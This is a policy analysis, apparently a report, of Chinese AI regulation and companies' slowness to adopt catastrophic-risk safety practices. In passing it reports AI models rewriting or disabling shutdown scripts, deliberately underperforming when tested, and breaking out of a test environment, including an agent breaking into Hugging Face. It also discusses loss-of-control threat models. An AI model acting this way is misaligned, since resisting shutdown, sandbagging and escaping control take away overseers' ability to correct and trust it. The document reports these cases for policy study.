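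1. The company prepares its model. A national standard covers how to filter the training data, how to label data and how to build the bank of test questions.
2. The company assesses the model itself. It asks the questions in every language and for every kind of output that the service offers, and checks whether the answers are acceptable.
3. Provincial officials review the application.
4. National officials review it again and, if they approve, add the service to a public register.
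5. After launch, the company keeps its questions up to date. Companies are in touch with the regulator every week and sometimes every day.

Political content comes first among the 31 risks the questions cover. In the sample questions that China Media Project examined, Taiwan's democratisation counts as undermining national unity, and academic research or public art can count as terrorism and extremism. Foreign developers also test for some of the other risks.

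A company that fails cannot legally offer its service to the Chinese public, which is far more serious for a chatbot business than an F from a foreign institute. After launch, officials can also press cloud providers to stop running a model, and Labenz thinks they could find an unregistered operator from its electricity use.

Companies have adapted thoroughly to the state's content rules. In 2025 China Media Project asked models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named no programmes and gave stock replies about the government's efforts to protect the traditions of all ethnic groups. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some, but also praised the government's work in Xinjiang. China Media Project reached the DeepSeek model through an outside provider, so the reply probably came from the model's training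 rather than from a filter on DeepSeek's own website. Chinese developers can evidently change how a model behaves when their business depends on it.

### Why the rules apply to services

Chinese regulation applies to the service a company offers rather than the underlying model. Officials want to know what a company is giving the public, whereas American safety researchers tend to ask what anyone could do with a model in the worst case.

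The Chinese approach assumes that a person in a mental health crisis will be using an app, because the strongest models, with around a trillion parameters, are too large to run on a laptop. The company behind the app can monitor conversations and cut off a user. Labenz thinks Americans dismiss this point too quickly.

This point is a good one about everyday harms but much weaker about catastrophic risk, since a well-funded attacker can afford the hardware and may need to succeed only once. The filing requirement also doesn't stop a developer from satisfying the regulator with a chatbot that has strong safeguards and then publishing the same model's weights for anyone to run without them.

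Chinese officials seem comfortable with open weights partly because they believe they could remove a dangerous model from the Chinese internet. Labenz calls this a blind spot. They may be able to, but no other government has the same control over its internet, and a pathogen made abroad with such a model could still reach China.

Filing covers only services in China, which also limits what Zhou Bowen's working group at TC260, the standards committee, could achieve through it. Ng suggests that officials could add biological weapons to the self-assessment, but the test would still apply only to those services unless officials also changed what filing covers.

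### The chatbot launches of 2023

The Chinese government has already held back its AI industry once. Labenz says regulators kept Chinese companies from launching competitors to ChatGPT for about six months in 2023 while officials wrote the standards. He is the only source for the length of the delay, so it may not be exact.

Waiting meant forgoing a lot of business, because ChatGPT had just shown how many people wanted such a product. But every Chinese developer had to wait, so none lost ground to a domestic rival by obeying. A company that delays a release voluntarily, as Zhipu did in August 2026, can lose ground to domestic rivals that don't. This gives companies a strong reason to prefer state rules, even if their executives agree with the scientists.

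The episode shows that Beijing can slow companies down, at least when it is worried about what chatbots might say. The episode is weaker evidence that Beijing would do the same over a danger that has not yet appeared, particularly now that AI matters more to the economy.

### Would a company be overstepping?

Labenz also thinks the safety frameworks are missing because companies and officials have settled into a division of labour that both consider legitimate. In his view, the government sets the standards, and a company that published its own would be more or less overstepping.

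The evidence that companies leave safety rules to the state is thin. Labenz calls it his best guess, based on conversations with researchers and company leaders whom he promised not to identify. Nobody else can check who told him what, or whether any executive said this. It is also a convenient explanation for an executive to give a foreign visitor, since it sounds better than admitting that the company didn't want to spend the money. Labenz counts the unfulfilled Seoul pledges as a real failure.

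Zhipu publicly promised in 2024 to write a framework, so it evidently did not think that doing so would be overstepping. Official writing about responsibility does not tell companies to wait either. In *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, a *People's Daily* article of 1 December, 张 (2026), the head of a provincial social science academy, gives the government the job of planning and setting standards. But he also wants companies to carry the main responsibility for the safety of their AI and to build safety assessments into research and operations. Chinese standards also let developers commission outside assessments, as DeepSeek did from Concordia AI.

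Fear of overstepping could therefore explain why a company published no red lines of its own, but not why it had no staff for catastrophic risk or ran no tests, since it could have hired staff and run tests without announcing a standard.

DeepSeek's policy is a partial counterexample. The company published its own rules two days after the *People's Daily* article, but it borrowed its red-line categories from a state-backed laboratory, as a company nervous about overstepping might do.

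### How catastrophic risk entered official texts

Catastrophic risk nearly became part of the filing process in 2024. That February, TC260 issued the technical document that companies followed for their self-assessments. TC260 suggested in it that providers pay close attention to long-term risks, including deception, self-replication, self-modification and help with cyber, biological or chemical weapons, but set no concrete tests for them. TC260 then began turning the document into a more authoritative national standard, and the first draft, in May, did not specify the long-term risks.

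Instead, TC260 now covers the subject in a separate series of documents, the AI Safety Governance Framework, which it publishes each September under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration.

Version 1.0 (2024) was the first to describe loss of control explicitly. Its drafters wrote that they could not rule out a future AI obtaining resources by itself, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report.

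Version 2.0 (2025) added a sudden leap in intelligence to that scenario and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that it also contained much more on weapons. The drafters worried that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposed keeping sensitive data on these weapons out of training. For extreme situations, they suggested "circuit breakers" and one-click controls. Version 2.0 was also the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the risks of open weights, though the drafters proposed little more than better assessment of the flaws that such models pass on.

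TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released on 14 September 2026, deals more closely with current events. It describes models that rewrote or disabled shutdown scripts, models that deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, and one that broke out of its test environment into a real system. It also raises the question of whether AI that improves itself could develop faster than people can predict or control, and calls for work on agreed norms for catastrophic risk. A separate appendix covers managing the risks of agents.

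The frameworks cover so many kinds of risk that it is easy to exaggerate their drafters' interest in catastrophe. Version 2.0 lists nearly thirty risks. Version 3.0 includes the danger that foreign export controls will cut off China's supply of chips and software, a matter of *anquan* in the sense of national security.

### Xi's speech and the *Qiushi* article

When Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that artificial intelligence always remains under human control", in ChinaTalk's translation. He was repeating much of what the Politburo had called for in April 2025. In July 2024, a major party meeting had already called for a system to oversee AI safety.

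Labenz considers it incomplete, but not wrong, to read Xi's "control" cynically as the party's control over society. Sheehan and Singer make a similar point about version 2.0, arguing that an AI that escaped human control would also escape the party's. Fears of losing human control and of losing party control can lead to the same safeguards, so companies may not need to know which matters more to Xi.

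Xi's words do influence what officials write. Two months after the speech, TC260 copied his sentence about human control word for word into the principles of version 3.0.

jacquesthibs reports that in mid-November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, went further and warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might come to pursue aims that people never wanted it to have, and so put humanity's existence at risk. According to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, no outlet of such authority had used stronger language on existential risk. Some Chinese readers take "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence.

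The journal's earlier coverage makes the change clearer. In *让技术永远成为人的工具*, an essay in a July issue, 文 (2026) worried that people would give up their own judgement to algorithms and lose sight of what makes life meaningful, but did not discuss human survival. A week later, after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, 钟 (2026) wrote in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary published on the journal's website, that more and more people saw loss of control as a real risk. 钟 urged leading AI companies everywhere to add guardrails, and blamed the incident on America's lax, market-led approach.

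Even so, the November article may represent only the journal's view, and it did not call for slower development. *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), a follow-up on the journal's website, 求是网, calls for governments to draw red lines that nobody may cross and to leave industry reasonable room to experiment.

### Which of these texts bind companies

Very little of this binds developers. The framework is guidance, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that regulators could measure companies against version 3.0 (华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). He added that companies that follow it voluntarily would gain their users' trust.

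In May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents that come closest to requiring developers to address loss of control. They require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent, and leave the final decision with the user. Reuters' summary of the security risks they identify includes "operational loss of control" but not biological weapons.

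China's State Council announced plans for a general AI law in 2023, but the legislature's later plans were vaguer, and by late 2025 the law no longer seemed urgent, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wanted the State Council to have the power to suspend the development or deployment of AI that threatened human survival. He acknowledged that Chinese lawyers disagreed on whether the country needed a comprehensive law. In August 2026 a foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up its research into legislation, and officials had announced plans for a law by the end of November.

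| Text | What it covers | Force on companies |
|---|---|---|
| Filing rules and their standard | Mainly content security | Binding in practice: without approval, no public service |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024–2026 | Loss of control in all three versions; weapons in much more detail from 2.0 | Guidance that regulators may use as a yardstick |
| Guidelines on agents, May 2026 | Agents that behave improperly | Duties to improve monitoring and intervention; no known pass mark |
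| Xi's speech, July 2026 | Misuse and loss of control | None directly, but officials write policy from it |
| *Qiushi* article, November 2026 | Threat to human survival | None |
| AI law | Whole life cycle of AI | Not yet passed |

By 2024, warnings from the scientists and their colleagues had therefore appeared in state documents, but not in the requirements companies must meet. If companies were waiting for the state to act, the harder question is why the state was slow to turn its own warnings into rules.

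### What the government puts first

The party prefers technical standards and tests to heavy regulation, largely because it wants growth. It hopes AI will help with falling prices and an ageing population. In version 3.0, TC260 makes innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务), though the same sentence makes preventing risk the starting point and goal of governance. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) found that Beijing's safety concerns were rising but still tied to technological progress and competition with other countries. A year later, Sheehan and Singer judged that Beijing gave more weight to development than to risk, in both words and actions.

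求是网's *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a commentary on Xi's speech, argues that AI development stagnates without speed and becomes reckless without stability. A developer could take this as encouragement to do safety work, but hardly as an instruction to stop development.

Beijing is especially unreceptive to warnings from America. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed slowing frontier AI development. China dismissed the American alarm as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). *Global Times*, a state newspaper, called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War" tactic. The same weekend, China's minister of state security wrote that advanced American models could endanger the country's critical infrastructure. That danger is a reason for China to strengthen its defences, and perhaps its models too.

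Officials can reject a slowdown and still want tests without contradicting themselves. But companies can infer from that rejection that nobody in Beijing will reward them for holding back merely because an American competitor has promised to.

In a November 2025 report, CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, ranked AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave loss of control over artificial general intelligence medium-to-low priority, below data leaks from chatbots in certain industries, because it considered loss of control extremely severe but unlikely in the near term. It still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

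If officials give a low priority to any danger that has not yet appeared, they will start preparing late for one that arrives suddenly. Version 2.0 says loss of control might happen this way. CAICT may since have changed its view, because the ranking predates the Hugging Face break-in and CAICT added tests for loss of control to its benchmark in February 2026.

A Chinese company worried about AI risk also had no obvious agency to turn to. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-2026 analysis, identifies the central problem as a gap between expertise and authority. The internet regulator, the industry ministry, the security ministries and the army all have a stake in frontier AI, but none of them is clearly in charge of judging its risks. The people who know most about testing models often have no power to give orders. America has much the same problem,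 yet several of its companies published safety frameworks, so the lack of a responsible agency does not by itself explain why Chinese companies didn't.

### Did the rules come before the steps of autumn 2026?

The explanation that companies leave safety rules to the state doesn't hold if taken strictly. A month before version 3.0 came out, Zhipu delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights. When DeepSeek published its policy in December, the AI law was still only a plan and the framework was guidance. The guidelines on agents are a partial exception, because the agent work ByteDance plans for its new team would help the company comply with them. But they don't explain why the team will also work on biological and nuclear risks.

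A looser version is more plausible, because companies could see that rules were coming. TC260 published version 1.0 and within four months drew up a list of standards to put it into effect. The standards on labelling AI-generated content have since come into force. Ten days after publishing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. Labenz also mentions a draft cybercrime law that would require monitoring for the mass production of malicious code. A company that moves early may also influence such rules by showing officials a method that works.

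The companies' choice of dangers fits this version. Moonshot and Tencent both limited hacking, which the state had already tested in detail. CAICT published results for Chinese coding models in the same report where it gave loss of control a low priority. People without expert knowledge got working attack code from the models in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. But foreign governments were also pressing Chinese developers about hacking, so the choice does not show that Beijing was the audience.

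Version 2.0 had recommended filtering training data about weapons of mass destruction, but not data about hacking. If the two companies were following the framework, they followed it loosely.

If companies act because they anticipate rules, that also leaves open why earlier signals had so little effect. Alibaba helped with version 2.0 and appears in its acknowledgements, so it knew about the drafters' concerns by September 2025. Nine months later it still had not published a safety framework. Xi's speech, the talks on export limits and the Hugging Face break-in may have made future rules seem more likely in the second half of 2026, though the break-in could also have worried executives directly.

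Companies talk to the regulator often, so officials may have privately asked for some of the autumn steps. But a common instruction would probably not have led to steps as different as a hiring drive, two changes to training data and a release policy. It seems more likely that each company guessed separately what officials, customers and foreign governments would want next.

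## Do the people who run the companies share the scientists' concern?

Another explanation for the companies' slowness is that concern about catastrophic risk belongs to professors and policy advisers, while founders and engineers either don't share it or don't think it is theirs to act on. This describes many engineers fairly well but founders less well, since several company leaders signed the scientists' statements. In both China and America, however, a founder's stated beliefs are a poor guide to what the company does.

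### A survey of students at two elite universities

Surveys of Chinese AI engineers are hard to find, but there is a good one of the students companies recruit from. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024, in *Survey*) questioned 1,028 students, about half from Tsinghua and half from Peking University. They recruited participants through online forums open only to current students and paid each between 3 and 20 yuan.

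| Statement or question | Agree or support | Disagree or oppose | Neutral or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85.3% | 6.0% | 8.7% |
| AI will do more good than harm | 80% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 32.6% | 17.5% |
| Developers worldwide should pause large AI systems for at least six months | 35.2% | 43.3% | 21% |
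| AI will develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States | 25.7% | 60.7% | 13.6% |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17.3% | 63.7% | 19.0% |

The students ranked AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. But when they ranked the dangers of AI itself, existential risk received the second-highest number of first-choice votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy, so a minority evidently took it very seriously.

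Americans seem more worried. In a YouGov poll that Corvino and Li used as a model, 44% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction. The comparison is rough, because the polls were about a year apart and the questions differed. But in another poll, Americans ranked AI last among causes of extinction, so public demand is not why American companies set up safety teams.

In a survey, Tsinghua students were less likely than Peking University students to expect AI to surpass human intelligence. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, who both work at Tsinghua, had by then been signing warnings for months. The survey doesn't show how many students had heard these warnings, but the two scientists' view was clearly not the usual one on their own campus.

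The students' views matter because Chinese laboratories rely on people of this age. The newsletter Interconnected describes doctoral students on internships of a year or two as the "workhorses" of the leading laboratories. They have full access to data and computing power, and their average age is in the mid-twenties. Some of the students who answered in 2024 may well be training models now. But the sample included students from all subjects, and those who went on to join AI companies may think differently from the rest.

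The 85.3% figure may be a little too high, because students had to give their WeChat accounts to receive payment, which could have made them careful when answering questions about the government. Even so, it suggests an attitude that would keep a young engineer quiet at work, since someone who thinks the state should regulate AI has less reason to raise the subject with a manager.

### What visitors heard in the laboratories

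Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, visited many of China's leading laboratories in spring 2026, including those of Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot. He writes in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that far fewer researchers there than in America had developed views on the long-term social risks of their models, or wanted to influence them. His questions simply confused researchers, as if he had made "a category error", because they saw their role as building the best model.

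Lambert first put this down to humility. He then corrected his post to say that the researchers had also grown up in a system that does not encourage debate about how society should change. The correction weakens his evidence about private beliefs, because the researchers may have had opinions that they were too cautious to share with a foreign visitor.

One reader, who claimed to work at one of the laboratories Lambert mentioned, disagreed with part of his account. The reader wrote that building superintelligence requires people mature enough to take responsibility for it, but that an engineering mindset and power often overwhelm this broader thinking. This is a single anonymous comment, but it describes a laboratory where some people have the concern and fail to persuade their colleagues. DeepSeek's Liu Shengyu also had strong views, though he worried more about his craft and concentrated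 power than about mass death.

Nathan Labenz reports on Cognitive Revolution that senior managers at one large technology company insisted to him that they cared about catastrophic risks, including biological and nuclear ones. They also had an AI agent that sent them daily reports on the American debate about AI safety. The group included the heads of marketing and communications, so this may have been partly public relations. Labenz doesn't name the company, so readers can't compare the managers' statement with its record. But at least some of its executives knew the arguments well, so the company's actions and omissions can't be explained by ignorance of the risks.

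### Executives who expect human-level AI

Chinese executives talk openly about building AGI but much less about what could go wrong with it. Interviewed in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics thinks Chinese companies take AGI and recursive self-improvement more seriously than most observers believe. He points out that DeepSeek and Moonshot both name AGI as a goal and that other companies discuss self-improvement with investors. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, June 2026) described Chinese developers as trying to close the gap with Anthropic on self-improvement.

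jacquesthibs suspects that the companies' beliefs stop there. His impression in November 2026 was that they expect human-level AI but not superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, and that this shapes how they think about risk. That would make sense. An AI as capable as a good engineer sounds like a useful employee, while Andrew Yao's warnings about control are mainly about systems smarter than the people in charge of them.

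Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI "inevitable" in a keynote at the company's cloud conference and said it would lead to superintelligence that could keep improving itself. According to NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*, this made Alibaba the first established Chinese technology giant to speak explicitly of both AGI and superintelligence. But Alibaba still had not published a safety framework in June 2026.

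Many Chinese founders also expect AGI to arrive by a slower route than Americans do. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian describes a loop in which a model perceives the physical world, acts in it through a robot, and learns from what happens. Zhang Peng of Zhipu has explained his company's aim in these terms. Wu argues that a model cannot keep improving on stored data alone, because such data contains only what people have already expressed.

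Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen also think that AI needs to learn through robots, yet they warn about losing control of it. Believing in this slower route to AGI may make loss of control seem distant, but it doesn't explain why some people worry and others don't.

All these statements call for some caution. Qian writes in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* that "AGI" is often just a business buzzword, and gives the example of an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that makes fun of the hype. Zhang Peng described his loop shortly before Zhipu sold shares to the public.

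Companies can also pursue self-improvement without calling it that. MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code, but it did not use the term. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. Executives may be just as quiet about their fears, especially if they think regulators and investors would punish them for admitting that a model is dangerous, so their silence is weak evidence that they are not worried.

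### Eric Xu and the argument for catching up first

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, made the most explicit argument for not worrying yet. On 17 September 2026, five days after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development, a reporter asked Xu about the American appeals. Xu replied that American developers, with their huge computing power, might perceive risks that Chinese developers could not. He suggested that Chinese companies "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel those risks too, according to Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026). He also wanted to balance development with managing risk.

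In the version Huawei published in October, which 凤凰网 carried, Xu added that people in the Chinese market may feel AI risk less strongly than Americans do. He said Chinese developers might come to feel the way leading American developers did once they had caught up.

Part of this is reasonable. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, also thinks that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous things because their models are more advanced (Stan, 2026, *‘Speed up their pace’*). Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 only after the model had become very good at hacking. If concern follows capability, more Chinese companies should act as their models improve, and several did so that autumn.

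But Xu's conclusion does not follow. A developer can learn about the danger without speeding up or building a more dangerous model, by testing the models it has and reading what other developers have found. Shanghai AI Laboratory could not rule out worrying biological abilities in most of the models it tested in 2025. DeepSeek's V4 Pro sometimes rewrote shutdown scripts, even though it was well behind the best American models.

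Huawei also has a commercial interest in the answer, because it is China's main domestic supplier of the equipment for training advanced models. Xu said the same day that the company could not make enough to meet demand. Jensen Huang, the head of the American chipmaker Nvidia, said that month that nobody in China talks about AI doom. That is wrong, because Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi do. Like Huawei, Nvidia sells the chips that faster development requires.

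Other Chinese developers rely on a milder version of the argument. Chorzempa says they see themselves as fast followers who can leave the hard problems of alignment and security to American labs and "piggyback" on the results. Labenz heard that the start-ups assume a model is safe to release if one with the same abilities has been on the American market for months and nothing terrible has happened. He compares this to Meta's reasoning when it released the weights of its Llama 2 and Llama 3 models about a year behind the leaders, and thinks Meta has so far been right.

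The argument is weaker for Chinese open-weight models in late 2026. The best of them is only about three months behind the best public American models, which leaves much less time for problems to appear. The American companies also keep their strongest models on their own servers, so the absence of a disaster there is little evidence that downloaded copies are safe. And Chinese developers can use their American rivals' safety research only when those rivals choose to publish it.

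### Andrew Yao's former students

Andrew Yao might have influenced the companies through his teaching. In 2005 he founded an undergraduate computer science programme at Tsinghua, usually called the Yao Class, which admits some of the country's best students. Two graduates now hold important posts at companies that develop large models. Yao Shunyu is chief AI scientist at Tencent, and Yin Qi, who co-founded the face-recognition company Megvii, became chairman of the start-up StepFun in January 2026.

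Tencent is the better case for a link because of Yao Shunyu's public warnings about hacking and biology and the steps the company took with Hy4. But he isn't known to have credited Andrew Yao or the programme with his views on safety. Tencent's specific practices more likely come from his time at OpenAI, though his teachers may have influenced him too.

StepFun co-founder Zhu Yibo signed the scientists' Shanghai statement in July 2025, about six months before Yin became the company's chairman.

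Wider ties to Tsinghua do not predict company practice well either. Zhipu, which has the closest ties through Tang Jie and Zhang Peng, was the first of the companies to delay a release for safety, but it still has no framework of its own. Tang taught Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, and Moonshot reduced its model's hacking ability without publishing a rule. DeepSeek had few links to the university's scientists, yet it published the most detailed rule. If concern reached companies mainly through a shared education, Zhipu and Moonshot should have been well ahead of DeepSeek on all four tests.

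The university connection is easier to see among people who test models. For example, the core members of Fangcun AI, which studied DeepSeek's agents, come from Tsinghua. Academic links seem to have more readily produced researchers who can examine a company's model than executives who change it.

### Few safety nonprofits and a new hub at Tsinghua

China largely lacks the donor-funded nonprofits in which American AI safety began. Labenz found that Chinese nonprofits need more official approval and mostly provide services that address recognised social problems. They cannot campaign politically, and donors prefer causes everybody can agree on.

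The university researchers who do most of the safety work are promoted one post at a time and have good reason not to seem eccentric. Over a meal, Labenz asked a professor with many safety papers whether colleagues compared estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. The professor said no, and was surprised that Americans did. He also said his colleagues didn't really read *AI 2027*, an American scenario about a race to superintelligence, because it was "too political". Labenz heard that some Chinese people suspect AI safety is a Western plot to hold China back, though he met nobody who said they believed it.

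This affects whom a company can hire. An American graduate can spend a few years testing models for deception at a nonprofit such as METR or Apollo Research, then take that experience to a company. A Chinese student of the same age is more likely to spend those years as an intern improving a company's next model. A Chinese company that wants a safety team therefore has few experienced people to choose from. It can retrain its own engineers, recruit from university groups, or look abroad, as ByteDance did when it advertised jobs in California.

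The shortage of trained people has eased considerably. In Concordia AI's database, Chinese safety research grew from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to 50 or 60 a month by mid-2026. Labenz's rough estimate for the English-speaking countries is between 50 and a few hundred a month. These counts don't measure the papers' quality, but many of the Chinese papers cover the same subjects as Western work, including deception, self-replication and models that detect when someone is testing them. The shortage is therefore a better explanation for a company having no safety team in 2023 than for it having none in the summer of 2026.

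Tsinghua opened an AI safety hub that July, a few days before the World AI Conference. It belongs to the university's College of AI, whose dean is Andrew Yao, according to Tsinghua IIIS. The hub has five founding board members, including a European professor who is moving to Tsinghua. It plans to host foreign researchers and pay for Chinese students to work at similar centres abroad. It is modelled on Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London, where safety researchers from different organisations work side by side.

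Labenz, who attended the launch on a visitor's invitation, understood that neither the government nor the university had provided the money, and thought it was probably philanthropic. If so, Chinese donors may be growing more willing to fund unusual work. The hub opened too late to have trained anyone for the safety steps the companies took in the autumn. Its effect on hiring will depend on whether its students later join developers such as Zhipu or Alibaba, and whether those companies let them make any decisions.

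Nonprofits also test companies' models from outside and criticise what they find. In China, Concordia AI does much of this work almost alone, and it provides the clearest links between the safety community and company practice. It assessed V4 Pro for DeepSeek and wrote guidance with Zhipu. No comparable document connects a developer to the Yao Class. Companies used such an organisation once it existed and they wanted help, which is a good reason to think that the lack of such institutions mattered.

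But a company can write a rule without a nonprofit. Alibaba has thousands of engineers and lawyers, and it could have copied from several foreign frameworks.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic are exceptions

OpenAI and Anthropic already employed safety researchers before 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton left Google and began to warn the public about AI, so famous scientists' warnings alone did not create the safety teams in American companies. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety. In March 2023, Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and many others signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause, but no leading laboratory did.

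Labenz argues that OpenAI and Anthropic raise the American average on safety almost by themselves. FAR.AI found that their models were the hardest to jailbreak, Google's and xAI's were easier, and the Chinese models were easier still. Concordia AI's tests gave a similar ranking. Anthropic sponsors Labenz's podcast, Cognitive Revolution, so his praise needs checking, but neither FAR.AI nor Concordia AI depends on the podcast.

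The Future of Life Institute's grades from summer 2026 support a weaker version of his claim. The five American companies in its index averaged 1.78 out of 4.3, while the three Chinese companies averaged 0.74. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, the American average falls to 1.33, so those two companies account for a little under half of the gap between the countries. Google DeepMind accounts for much of the rest. Meta and xAI average 0.99, not far above Zhipu's 0.88.

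Meta and xAI make a useful comparison because their leaders have taken opposite views on whether AI threatens humanity's survival. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, publicly dismissed the idea. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has warned about the danger for over a decade. He signed the pause letter, and in September 2026 he agreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown, as 凤凰网 notes. If a leader's concern were enough to ensure good safety practice, xAI's should be much better than Meta's.

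Meta got a D+ and xAI an F. Meta publishes a safety policy and tests its models, while the institute's experts saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Musk's concern has evidently not led xAI to hire the staff or adopt the procedures needed to act on it. At OpenAI and Anthropic, people who worried about catastrophe did research, ran tests and took part in decisions, though managers could still overrule them. Both companies have since weakened some of their promises.

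The American comparison cannot show how much the staff's beliefs matter, because OpenAI and Anthropic also have some of the most capable models and a great deal of money. Xu would expect them to be the most careful because companies with more capable models encounter the dangers first. Someone who thinks safety depends mainly on resources would also expect them to be the most careful.

Resources seem to matter in China. Concordia AI reviewed ten major companies and found that five had recently published a safety evaluation alongside a model, though not with every release. Labenz's impression was that large established companies do more of this work than start-ups, perhaps because they have more to lose, can afford it more easily or have more mature internal rules. Tencent and ByteDance fit that pattern, but Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which lacks a framework, do not.

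The Chinese cases otherwise look more like Meta and xAI than like Anthropic. Tang Jie of Zhipu had signed the scientists' recommendations, but the company's accounts did not show investors whether it spent anything on safety. Liang Wenfeng had said very little, but his company wrote a rule before Zhipu did. ByteDance's new team could become the closest Chinese equivalent to a group of staff who share the concern, if its members gain some say over releases.

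### Competition, chips and culture

Three other explanations do not depend on whether executives are worried. One is competition, which is intense. Bloomberg Intelligence counted nearly 1,000 large language models in China, according to Thorbecke. If competition explains the companies' behavior, we would expect them to avoid steps that take time or reduce performance but accept easy ones. That fits Zhipu's short delay, but not the lack of written rules at companies that could have produced them with almost no effort.

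Computing power is also scarce, and Interconnects describes a desperate demand for Nvidia's chips at every laboratory. A shortage would lead companies to cut back on large safety experiments, so the companies with the most chips should run the most of them. ByteDance's promise of computing power for its new team is consistent with this, but Alibaba does less than its large cloud business would suggest. A shortage also wouldn't prevent any company from writing a safety framework, which takes no extra chips.

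ByteDance, Moonshot, Tencent and DeepSeek took four different steps in less than two months. This fits poorly with cultural explanations, which imply that Chinese companies will behave alike and change slowly. Such explanations emphasise education, or the science fiction that ChinaTalk's founder Jordan Schneider thinks shaped the people who build AI in the West. In his interview with Thompson, Matt Sheehan makes the narrower claim that Americans tend to fit every new event into a story about approaching AGI, while China's political leaders judge the evidence without that conclusion in mind. If company executives think the same way as those leaders, an incident such as the Hugging Face break-in would influence them more than years of warnings from Andrew Yao.
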